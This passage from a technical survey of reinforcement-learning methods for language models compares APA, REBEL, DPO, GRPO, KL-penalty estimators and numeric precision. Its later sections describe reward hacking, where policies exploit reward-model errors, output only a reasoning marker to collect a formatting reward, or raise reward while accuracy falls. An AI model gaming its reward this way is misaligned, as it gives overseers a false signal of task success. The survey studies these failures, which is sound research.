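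Computing $Z(s)$ would require the advantage of every token in the vocabulary, and a sampled response provides an estimate only for the tokens it contains. APA sets $Z(s)$ to 1, so its logarithm disappears and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{APA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} - \frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

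With $\beta = 0.1$, a token with an advantage of 0.05 should become $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as probable as under the reference model. This target does not depend on the token's probability under the old policy, so the loss needs no ratio $\rho$ to clip. The main setting is $\beta$, although APA still needs a learning rate, a critic and settings for estimating advantages.

The approximation $Z(s) \approx 1$ is reasonable only when advantages are small compared with $\beta$. In the cat-naming example, $Z$ is 1.19 at $\beta = 1$ but about 894 at $\beta = 0.1$. At the smaller $\beta$, the loss would be lowest if "Felix" had a log-probability of 6.8, but a log-probability can't exceed zero.

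Zhu and colleagues justify the approximation $Z \approx 1$ by expanding the exponential. Advantages average zero under the policy that produced them, so while that policy is close to the reference model, $Z$ differs from 1 by only about half the variance of $A/\beta$. Most of their experiments use $\beta = 0.1$, which keeps the error below 10% if the standard deviation of the advantages is under about 0.045 points. They don't report how large the advantages were. They also point out that the loss fell very slowly at their learning rate, so the policy changed little and the normaliser hardly mattered. But a policy that has changed little may also be far from APA's target.

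### A target that moves

appliedAI's *advantage policy alignment*, a short review of the method, places APA in a long line of simple algorithms that began with reward-weighted regression in 2007. Its closest relative there is advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which Zhu and colleagues used as a second baseline. AWR trains the policy to imitate its own tokens, giving more weight to the better ones:

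$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AWR}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right)\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

This loss follows from minimising the KL divergence between the target $\pi^*$ and the policy, but AWR replaces the reference model with the previous policy so that it can use fresh samples. Each round's target is therefore proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}\exp(A/\beta)$, and the changes accumulate. In the cat-naming example with $\beta = 1$, one complete round gives "Felix" a probability of 56%. After ten rounds, the policy is the same as the optimum for $\beta = 0.1$, which almost always answers "Felix".

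APA's target in this example stays at 56% in every round. In longer responses, the target moves somewhat because a token's advantage depends on what the policy generates afterwards, but the calculation still starts from the reference model. Zhu and colleagues claim convergence only for a fixed advantage function.

AWR's exponential weights are another likely source of trouble. A token with an advantage of 1 has a weight of 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. Zhu and colleagues found that AWR's loss exploded at $\beta = 0.1$, so most of their experiments compare APA at 0.1 with AWR at 1.

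### What the theorem guarantees

The paper's Theorem 1 shows that a policy minimising APA's loss over unlimited samples matches $\pi^*$ on every token that $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ could generate. It also shows that if a policy minimises the loss on $n$ sampled tokens, its expected loss is, with high probability, at most of the order of $\sqrt{d \log n / n}$, where $d$ is the number of trainable parameters.

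Both parts assume that the network can represent $\pi^*$ exactly. The second part also requires bounded advantages, a minimum probability for every token, and log-probabilities that change smoothly with the parameters. The proof also treats $Z(s)$ as exactly 1. If $Z(s)$ differs from 1, the unnormalised target is not a probability distribution, and no policy can bring the loss to zero on every token.

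The theorem also describes the minimum of the loss in a single round, and doesn't show that training reaches it. The bound for finite samples is informative only when the sampled tokens far outnumber the trainable parameters, which is unusual in RLHF. Still, Zhu and colleagues note that nobody had established comparable convergence results for PPO or AWR.

The guarantee covers only tokens that the old policy is likely to write, and this limitation showed up in practice. APA performed badly when used to train 125-million- and 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed set of existing responses instead of fresh ones.

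### The experiments

The largest comparison of the three methods used LLaMA-7B and questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. An answer's score rose by roughly one point with each doubling of its votes, and the answer that the questioner accepted got a bonus point. The researchers adjusted the settings so the three methods ended at similar KL divergences. APA reached a higher reward than PPO and AWR, and did so sooner. AWR was unstable to some degree with every setting they tried. GPT-4 also preferred APA's answers to those of PPO and the SFT model.

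The second comparison used Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and Pythia models with 125 million, 1 billion and 6 billion parameters. The researchers trained only the last two layers of each network, for 20,000 steps per run, and repeated each run with three random seeds. APA earned the highest reward at every size. PPO's reward began to fall partway through training in the two smaller models, while APA and AWR remained stable. In the largest model, PPO was steadier and kept the policy slightly closer to the reference model than APA did.

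It isn't clear that model size caused PPO's improvement. The batch size was 8 for the smallest model, 2 for the middle one and 1 for the largest, and the smallest model's learning rate was eight times that of the others. Zhu and colleagues mention the smaller batches as a possible reason for the improvement.

APA also needed some tuning for Dolly, a 7-billion-parameter model, where the researchers raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 to stabilise training. APA then improved on the original model, whereas PPO did not and AWR's reward dropped straight away. They ran this test with only two seeds.

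The rewards in these plots come from the reward model used in training, so the results are good evidence that APA is better at raising that score, but weaker evidence that people would prefer its responses. Only the StackExchange experiment included an outside judge.

To diagnose PPO's problems, the researchers removed the KL control in one run of the 125-million-parameter model. The reward rose above APA's, but the KL divergence was much larger. With the controller, starting from $\beta = 0.05$, the reward fell midway through training. The researchers attribute this fall to the policy having drifted so far that the penalty outweighed the reward, and they attribute PPO's drops in performance more generally to the controller.

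A falling reward may also mean that the controller is working. If the policy has overshot its KL target, $\beta$ rises until the policy moves back, and the policy loses some of the reward it had gained. The two over-optimised runs by Huang and colleagues had high rewards and terrible summaries, so a loss of reward does not prove that the text got worse. The test compared the controller only with no penalty. A run with a fixed $\beta$ would have helped separate the controller's effect from the penalty's.

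### Is there evidence of mode collapse?

The paper's abstract lists mode collapse among PPO's problems and states that APA improves a model "without collapsing to deterministic output". None of the paper's experiments measures the diversity of outputs. The main text and appendices report rewards, KL divergences and GPT-4's preferences, but not entropy, the similarity of responses to the same prompt, or the variety of their wording.

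The KL divergence provides some indirect evidence. A policy that always gives the same response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a divergence of $-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The StackExchange runs set PPO's target at 6. If that target applies to whole responses, as in Ziegler and colleagues' work, a policy at the target could be deterministic only if the reference model produced the same response about once in 400 samples. This is unlikely for an answer of up to 128 tokens, so a small divergence makes this extreme form of collapse implausible.

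It does not rule out a milder loss of diversity, such as every answer having the same opening or structure. It also cannot show that APA preserves more variety than PPO, because the researchers matched the two methods' divergences in that experiment. They did show that PPO's reward sometimes deteriorates, which is evidence about training collapse.

### Does clipping matter?

Zheng and colleagues found that the clipping range made little difference and the KL penalty a great deal. Zhu and colleagues' criticism of clipping is compatible with this result. Their argument is mathematical, and the bias they describe could be real but too small to matter. The result isn't contradicted by their experiments either, which didn't vary the clipping range.

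The effect of clipping depends on how often $\rho$ leaves the clipping range. Zheng and colleagues used such a low learning rate that few tokens may have reached the limit, in which case changing it would do little. PPO deteriorated in two of Zhu and colleagues' models. The smallest had a learning rate 16 times as high as Zheng and colleagues', but the other, with 1 billion parameters, had one only twice as high. The steadier 6-billion-parameter model also had a learning rate twice as high, so the learning rate can't be the whole explanation. Neither group reports how many tokens were clipped.

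The mathematics of the two updates also suggests that clipping is not the main difference. For one token, the direction in which APA changes the policy is

$$-\nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{APA}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\left(A - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta.$$

This is an ordinary policy-gradient step with a KL penalty subtracted from the advantage. PPO's first update in each round, which clipping doesn't affect, has the same form. The main difference in that update is that PPO includes the penalty in the rewards, so its critic must predict future penalties as well as the reward model's score, and an adaptive controller keeps changing those penalties. APA applies the penalty directly to each token, so its critic predicts only the score. This simpler treatment of the KL penalty may explain why APA is steadier.

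If so, the two groups agree more than they appear to. Both consider keeping the policy near the reference model essential, and APA has a KL penalty built into its target. Zhu and colleagues object to a penalty whose weight changes during training, while Zheng and colleagues got their stable runs with a fixed one. In both studies, weakening the constraint raised the reward and let the policy drift further. The groups differ more in how they interpret that reward. Zhu and colleagues mostly treat a higher reward as success, whereas in Zheng and colleagues' runs it could be a symptom of pattern collapse.

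### Regression after APA

Zhu and colleagues used APA to train Starling-7B-alpha, a chat model released in November 2023. Its model card, copied on Hugging Face's *Starling LM 7B alpha 3.0bpw h6 exl2* page, reports a score of 8.09 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions whose answers GPT-4 grades. At the time, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had scored higher. Zhu's team went back to PPO for the next version, *Starling-LM-7B-beta*, which Nexusflow published in March 2024 and which scored 8.12. The team had also changed the base model and moved to a 34-billion-parameter reward model, so the two scores don't show which algorithm is better.

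Other researchers kept the squared error and removed the weakest step in APA's derivation. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, sample two responses, $y$ and $y'$, to the same prompt and regress on the difference between their rewards:

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\right)^2.$$

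Here $\pi_t$ is the current policy, and $1/\eta$ corresponds to $\beta$. The normaliser is the same for both responses, so it cancels exactly and need not be assumed to be near 1. REBEL works with whole responses and needs no critic. In the cat-naming example with $\eta = 1$, "Felix" scores one point higher than "Luna", so the odds of "Felix" against "Luna" should rise by a factor of $e$, from 0.5 to 1.36, which matches the exact optimum for $\beta = 1$.

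Gao and colleagues add two objections to Zhu and colleagues' criticism of clipping. First, clipping applies the same limit to every ratio, so a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the objective becomes flat, even though a larger change would barely alter the distribution and a limit on total KL divergence would allow it. Second, clipped tokens stop contributing to the update, which wastes part of the batch.

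REBEL, like AWR, measures distance from the previous policy rather than the starting one. The REBEL paper argues that a policy tied to its starting point can keep changing while staying at a fixed distance from it, which makes steady improvement hard to prove. The drawback is that changes accumulate, as they do in AWR. If every regression succeeds perfectly, $T$ rounds multiply the original probabilities by $\exp(T\eta r)$, and the policy becomes more and more concentrated unless the reward itself includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

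Gao and colleagues used REBEL to train a model with the same base model, reward model and prompts as Starling-7B-alpha, and compared it directly with the released APA model. AlpacaEval, a test of chat ability, measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's. Its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, uncorrected |
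|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.69 | 12.2% | 11.7% |
| APA | 7.43 | 14.7% | 14.2% |
| REBEL | 8.06 | 17.3% | 12.8% |

REBEL leads on the first two measures and APA on the third. The MT-Bench gap of 0.63 points is hard to interpret because the APA model scores 0.66 points lower here than on its own model card.

REBEL's lead over well-tuned PPO was small. When 2.8-billion-parameter models summarized Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred REBEL's summaries to human-written ones 70.2% of the time, and PPO's 67.4% of the time. At 6.9 billion parameters, the figures were 78.1% and 77.6%. REBEL used less memory and time than PPO, but its policies ended slightly further from the reference model at the two model sizes where Gao and colleagues measured the distance.

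Work on regression losses continued in 2025. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) builds on REBEL and also pairs responses to eliminate the normaliser. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) uses advantages again, with reward scores from another language model. It describes PPO as notably stable and mainly criticises its complexity. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) brings back the adaptive coefficient without a target divergence. It chooses a separate $\beta$ for each training example in DPO, using calculations that DPO already performs.

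## Sensitivity in the algorithms that followed PPO

Training runs still collapse under DPO and GRPO, which replaced PPO in much of language-model training, even though both have fewer settings and drop the critic, the most likely source of PPO's sudden breakdowns. The outcome now often depends on choices that received little attention in 2023, such as the formula for estimating the KL penalty or the number format used to store probabilities.

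Most of the evidence since 2025 comes from tasks with checkable answers, mainly mathematics. A program marks each response right or wrong, so there is no reward model to exploit.

### DPO and its dependence on data

DPO starts from the formula for the optimal policy and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Once $Z(x)$ cancels, the loss for training a reward model becomes a loss for the policy itself:

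$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The policy generates no text during training, so there are no advantages to estimate, normalise or clip. The main remaining settings are $\beta$, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the data.

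DPO can be fairly tolerant of changes to $\beta$ and the learning rate. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports a sweep with an 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on a legal test set was 70.1% at $\beta = 0.01$, 73.7% at 0.1 and 72.9% at 0.2. The best learning rate was $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Training was too slow at a quarter of that rate, and $5 \times 10^{-5}$ caused spikes in the gradient. Over a twentyfold range of either setting, accuracy varied by less than 5 points. Each run used one random seed, though, and accuracy doesn't measure whether a model still writes well. The driving model that repeated "textt", for example, had nearly perfect ranking accuracy.

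DPO has a different weakness, which is that its loss can stay the same when the policy moves probability to answers missing from the preference data. In the cat-naming example, suppose the only recorded comparison is that "Felix" beat "Luna". The loss then depends only on the ratio of those two probabilities, so a policy that answers "Felix" 90% of the time and "Luna" 10% has the same loss as one that answers "Felix" 9%, "Luna" 1% and "Biscuit" 90%.

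*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to prove that DPO can arrive at policies that PPO can't. The proof requires a response to which the reference model gives zero probability. Real language models give every response some probability, and in that case a reward model fitted to the same comparison could also overrate "Biscuit". PPO's practical advantage is that it samples from the policy during training. If the policy starts to answer "Biscuit", the KL penalty applies to that answer, whereas DPO trains only on "Felix" and "Luna".

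Xu and colleagues also showed how much DPO depends on its data. They trained Llama-2-7B to put safety before helpfulness, starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions. After DPO, only 55.4% of its responses were safe. Fine-tuning first on safe responses from the preference dataset raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%. Removing pairs in which both were safe brought it to 95.8% but made the model much less helpful. PPO reached 99.5% from the same instruction-tuned model. Repeating DPO on fresh responses closed the safety gap with PPO, but not the gap in helpfulness.

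### The PPO settings that mattered in 2024

When Xu and colleagues wrote their paper, DPO led many academic benchmarks, while the best-known commercial assistants used PPO. They suspected that academic PPO runs used poor settings, so they started from a baseline with a batch size of 64 and added three changes one at a time. The last change was to update the reference model slowly toward the policy.

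| Training | Dialogue score (7B model) | Introductory coding problems solved in 5 tries (34B model) | Contest problems solved in 1,000 tries (34B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

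On the dialogue task, which used human preferences, every version of PPO beat the SFT model by a wide margin and the settings hardly mattered. On code, the baseline settings made the model worse than it was with no reinforcement learning. A setting that makes little difference on one task can therefore do serious damage on another. The comparison doesn't prove that training on human-preference rewards is less sensitive to settings, because the two tasks also differed in model size and the dialogue score came from another reward model.

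With these changes, PPO outperformed DPO. GPT-4 judged PPO's dialogue response better in 42% of comparisons, DPO's better in 30%, and the rest tied. The model trained with DPO solved none of the contest problems and often wrote meaningless fragments of code.

### REINFORCE-style methods and GRPO

REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, is the simplest policy-gradient method. It changes the log-probability of each response in proportion to its reward $R$ minus a baseline $b$:

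$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average direction. PPO's critic provides a baseline for each token. RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, instead uses the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. REINFORCE++ normalises across the whole batch. GRPO compares each response with its group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

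$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}.$$

If one of eight answers to a maths problem is right, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the others get −0.4. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the group provides no training signal.

Methods without a critic do not need a critic learning rate, a critic initialisation or the $\lambda$ of generalised advantage estimation, but they do require choosing how many responses to sample per prompt and what to divide the advantages by. GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss. Common versions of all three methods keep PPO's ratio $\rho$ and its clipping.

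### Ten algorithms with the same settings

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CPGD*, compared ten algorithms on reasoning problems, using a 7-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. All used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and eight responses per prompt, with no penalty for drifting from the reference model. RLOO, REINFORCE++, GRPO and GRPO without clipping all collapsed partway through training.

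The group attributes GRPO's instability to PPO's clipping, which sets no upper limit on the ratio $\rho$ when a token's advantage is negative. With $A = -1$, $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\rho = 10$, the objective is $\min(-10, -1.2) = -10$, so this token's gradient gets ten times the weight it would have at a ratio of 1. A few such tokens can dominate an update. GRPO stayed stable when the group either capped the ratio at 3 for negative advantages or added a KL penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy.

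Dropping the ratio and using a plain policy gradient gave stable training curves, but the model stopped reasoning. Some of its responses contained only the marker that opens its reasoning, which was enough to earn a reward for correct formatting. Clipping prevented this, even though only about 1% of ratios reached the limit. Clipping can therefore determine the outcome of a run even when it rarely applies. Zheng and colleagues found that PPO's clipping range made little difference, but they varied the range without removing clipping.

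The group's own method, CPGD, remained stable. It combines clipping with a small penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The comparison puts the other methods at a disadvantage, because the same learning rate may not suit them all. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a lower learning rate or early stopping can partly prevent the collapse. They also left out the penalty that had given Zheng and colleagues their most stable runs.

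### Where the KL penalty goes

Programs can only estimate the KL divergence, from the tokens that the policy happened to write. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, study two common formulas. If $u = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for a sampled token, they are

$$K1 = -\log u, \qquad K3 = u - 1 - \log u.$$

Suppose the cat-naming policy's probabilities for "Luna", "Felix" and "Biscuit" have moved from 60%, 30% and 10% to 45%, 50% and 5%. For the three names in that order, K1 is −0.29, 0.51 and −0.69, and K3 is 0.05, 0.11 and 0.31. Weighted by the new probabilities, both average 0.091, which is the true KL divergence.

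K1 and K3 affect training differently. Subtracting K1 from the reward penalises "Felix", which has become too common, and favours "Biscuit", which has become too rare. Both changes pull the policy back towards the reference model. K3 is never negative, and here it is largest for "Biscuit", so subtracting it from the reward makes "Biscuit" even rarer and can push the policy away from the reference model.

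GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, and the program differentiates it with the sampled tokens held fixed. For K1 the average gradient is zero, because $\sum_y \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta = \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta = \nabla 1 = 0$, so the penalty adds noise but does not restrain the policy, whatever the value of $\beta$. K3 in the loss does pull the policy back, although it minimises the divergence in the other direction, from the policy to the reference model, one token at a time.

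| Formula | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct gradient, stable | Zero gradient on average, often unstable |
| K3 | Biased gradient, collapsed | Biased gradient, stable |

Shah and colleagues tested K1 and K3, each in the reward and in the loss, on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at four values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every value. K1 in the loss made the Llama model unstable at three of the four values. Of the two stable choices, K1 in the reward, the classic PPO arrangement, did better than GRPO's K3 in the loss. With Qwen at $\beta = 0.05$, it scored about 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside the training data.

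A reported value of $\beta$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula estimates the divergence and where the program applies that estimate. Two programs can both use $\beta = 0.1$ and an unbiased estimate while only one of them restrains the policy.

To save time, large training systems often learn from responses that an older version of the policy wrote. When Shah and colleagues did this in the same study, with versions up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old, training without a KL penalty could become unstable. Either stable form of the penalty steadied it, even with $\beta$ at 0.005. These runs had no learned reward model to over-optimise and no critic whose estimates could go wrong, so keeping the policy near its starting point can evidently prevent breakdowns with other causes.

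### Rounding errors

Most training systems generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another. The two use the same weights but do the arithmetic differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The responses therefore come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained, which biases the gradient.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, trace the problem to BF16, the usual 16-bit number format. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and about 1.0010 in FP16, an older format. FP16's extra precision comes with a much smaller range, which is why developers had largely abandoned it.

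Such errors grow with the length of a response. If each token's log-probability is off by 0.01 in a random direction, the total error for a 200-token chat reply is typically about 0.14, which changes the response's probability by about 15%. For 8,000 tokens of reasoning, the total error is typically about 0.9, which changes the probability by a factor of more than two.

To test whether this matters, Qi and colleagues collected 1,460 maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should learn to solve nearly all of them. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one software package and 84% in another, then collapsed. Correcting for the mismatch at each token delayed the collapse, while correcting for it over whole responses prevented the collapse, but learning was slow and stopped at 95%. With FP16 in both programs, even a simple policy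 gradient reached 99%.

In FP16, the algorithms performed almost identically. If that holds widely, some of the differences between algorithms in BF16 reflect how well each one tolerates rounding errors. The benefit of FP16 also appeared in a 14-billion-parameter model, in a mixture-of-experts model (which activates only some of its parts for each token) and with LoRA. In very large models, some values may still overflow FP16's range.

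The gap between the two programs grew before every collapse and stayed bounded in the stable runs, so it may be a more dependable early warning than response length.

### The model that always answered 50%

In most of these cases, a run broke down and its accuracy fell. In one study of human decision-making, a single setting instead produced a distributional collapse. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025; not the group behind APA) trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to predict what proportion of people would choose each of two gambles. For each of 13,102 problems, the model wrote 12 responses, each with some reasoning and a prediction. The reward was 1 minus the distance between the predicted and true proportions, plus up to 0.5 for correct formatting.

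With the original GRPO, the model came to reason the same way on every problem, working out the expected value of each gamble and then answering 50%. A squared-error reward, a cross-entropy reward and bonuses for varied predictions did not help. The collapse stopped when the researchers no longer divided advantages by the group's standard deviation. The model trained this way had a mean squared error of 0.0148 on new problems, compared with 0.0694 before training and 0.0144 for supervised fine-tuning.

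Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how large the reward differences in a group are. Suppose 71% of people chose the second gamble, nine responses predict 30% and three predict 70%. The three better responses earn 0.4 more reward. If instead nine predict 50% and three predict 51%, the better three earn only 0.01 more. After division, the advantages are the same in both cases, about +1.7 for the better three and −0.6 for the other nine.

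On a problem where people split evenly, if 11 responses predict 50% and one predicts 51%, the 51% response gets an advantage of about −3.3 for being off by one point. Without dividing by the standard deviation, it would get −0.009. Zhu, Xie and colleagues attribute the collapse to this extra weight on problems with little variation in reward. They also note that 50% was the most common figure in the human data, which may be why the model settled there. The arithmetic alone doesn't explain why it settled at 50%, because division also magnifies the pull away from 50% on other problems.

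A penalty or bonus on the output could have reduced the collapse without fixing its cause, but the bonuses for varied predictions failed. The repaired algorithm found a better policy under the same reward, so the collapsed policy was not optimal and training had, in Korbak and colleagues' terms, missed its target.

In a control experiment, the researchers used the repaired algorithm but replaced the human data with random proportions between 0 and 100%. The model again answered 50% every time, but this time 50% was the best possible prediction because the problems contained no information about their random answers. The model's reasoning also turned into gibberish in several languages, since the reward depended only on the prediction and format.

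### Large sweeps

A much larger study found that advantage normalisation hardly matters. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing training choices, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They fitted each method's results with a curve that rises and levels off,

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B},$$

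where $C$ is the amount of computation, $R_0$ the starting score, $R_{\max}$ the ceiling, $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ the point at which half the gain has arrived, and $B$ the steepness of the rise. This separates choices that make learning faster from those that change how good the model can eventually become.

Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, dividing them by the batch's, and not dividing them at all gave similar results. The two findings are compatible if the type of reward matters. With right-or-wrong rewards and 16 responses per prompt, the standard deviation of a group containing both right and wrong answers is between 0.24 and 0.5, so division can change the relative weight of two problems by a factor of only about two. With continuous rewards, the standard deviation can be arbitrarily close to zero, and the factor can be in the hundreds.

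Precision and the form of the loss did change the ceiling. Computing only the final layer in 32-bit precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, although Qi and colleagues cite work in which this partial fix did not prevent collapse. GSPO and CISPO, two losses that handle the ratio $\rho$ differently, reached much higher ceilings than a GRPO variant with PPO-style clipping.

Khatri and colleagues kept their first tests to about 4,000 GPU-hours because some choices became unstable beyond that. Some methods that led early levelled off at lower performance than others. Short tests can therefore lead to the wrong choice of settings, and so can evaluations on too few samples. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed training runs on one or a few GPUs, describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when the number of samples grew from 36 to 500.

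The best batch size still depends on the learning rate, as it did with PPO. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size in GRPO. With 1,024 prompts per batch, the model reached a score of 77% in 29% less time than with 128. With 2,048 prompts, reaching that score took 23% longer than with 128, because the model needed about 1.6 times as many samples. The paper recommends first retuning the settings that depend on batch size, then enlarging the batch only while the gain in speed outweighs the extra samples.

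### From checkable answers to human preferences

Of this evidence, only Xu and colleagues' dialogue and safety experiments and the legal DPO sweep used preference data. The other experiments used rewards for correct answers or, in the choice study, accurate predictions. Some of their findings should still apply to training on preference data. The gradients of K1 and K3 and the gap in PPO's clipping don't depend on what produces the reward. Rounding errors don't either, though they should do less damage in chat, where responses are usually shorter.

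In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) ran PPO with learned reward models on language models of 70 to 410 million parameters. In BF16, the probability ratios of models under 200 million parameters could exceed a million within the first few steps. Extreme reward scores also led policies to produce incoherent text. They switched to 32-bit precision, normalised and clipped the rewards, skipped batches with an average ratio above 5, and restored earlier weights after a numerical error. All 15 combinations of model and dataset then trained stably. But the preference data were artificial: the worse response in each pair was a truncated, shuffled or mismatched text, which is far easier to recognise than a slightly less helpful answer.

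On advantage normalisation, RLHF is closer to the gambling study than to the mathematics sweep, because a reward model gives continuous scores. If a policy's responses to a prompt become nearly identical, GRPO will magnify any small differences in their scores, including the reward model's noise. None of these studies tested this effect directly, but it is a reason not to rely on the finding that normalisation makes no difference.

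Findings about the strength of the KL penalty carry over least from checkable rewards to reward models. In Shah and colleagues' stable runs on fresh responses, a smaller $\beta$ gave better results, and Khatri and colleagues used no KL penalty. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one is just as accurate after the policy has drifted, but a reward model may not be. The weak penalties that work in mathematics led to pattern collapse in Zheng and colleagues' PPO runs. Checkable rewards can also mislead, as in a run Verma describes in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

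## Errors in the reward model and over-optimisation

A reward model learned from human comparisons overrates some responses, and training makes the policy more likely to produce them. The policy then scores higher by exploiting errors in the reward rather than by doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. This can also make the policy repetitive, because probability concentrates on the most overrated responses.

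### From an overrated feature to a repeated answer

Reward model errors often start with a real pattern in the data. If people tend to prefer longer answers because these contain more information, a reward model can predict their choices fairly well by rewarding length itself. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) name length and an overly agreeable tone as cues that reward models often overfit to. Relying on such cues does little harm while the responses being scored resemble those people compared in the training data.

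Suppose the cat-naming model has a fourth possible answer, a long paragraph in praise of the cat that never gets round to a name. The reference model writes it once in 1,000 times, so raters almost never see it. Its true reward is 0, but the reward model gives it 5 points for its length. The other rewards are correct, and "Biscuit" now has a probability of 9.9%. The optimal policies are then as follows:

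| KL coefficient | "Felix" | The paragraph | Reward model's average score | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 0.1% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 54% | 3.6% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 51% | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 5.0 | 0.0 |

At $\beta = 1$, training improves the model. At 0.5, it leaves the model worse than it was at the start, and at 0.25 it leaves the model with one useless answer. The change is so abrupt because the optimal policy depends exponentially on the reward divided by $\beta$. The paragraph's reward is 3 points higher than that of "Felix", which multiplies its relative probability by 20 at $\beta = 1$, by 403 at 0.5 and by about 163,000 at 0.25.

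A real policy reaches this point gradually. Padded answers receive positive advantages, so they make up more of the next batch, and the policy moves further from the responses that raters compared. The pattern collapse described by Zheng and colleagues fits this process.

Narrowing can also make the scores less reliable. *ArenaRL* (2026) describes this problem in agents whose answers a language model scores. When all of a policy's responses become similarly good, the real differences between them shrink but the scoring noise doesn't, so chance or a preference for length decides which response wins.

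### Measuring over-optimisation

Measuring this effect with human raters would take a very large number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. They optimised with either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

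The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold reward follows

$$R_{\mathrm{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a' - b'd),$$

where $a$, $b$, $a'$ and $b'$ are constants fitted to the data. For PPO, the peak is at $d^* = e^{a/b-1}$ and its height is $b\,d^*$. The gain is back to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, whatever the constants are.

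Take $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$ as an illustration, with reward in standard deviations of the gold score:

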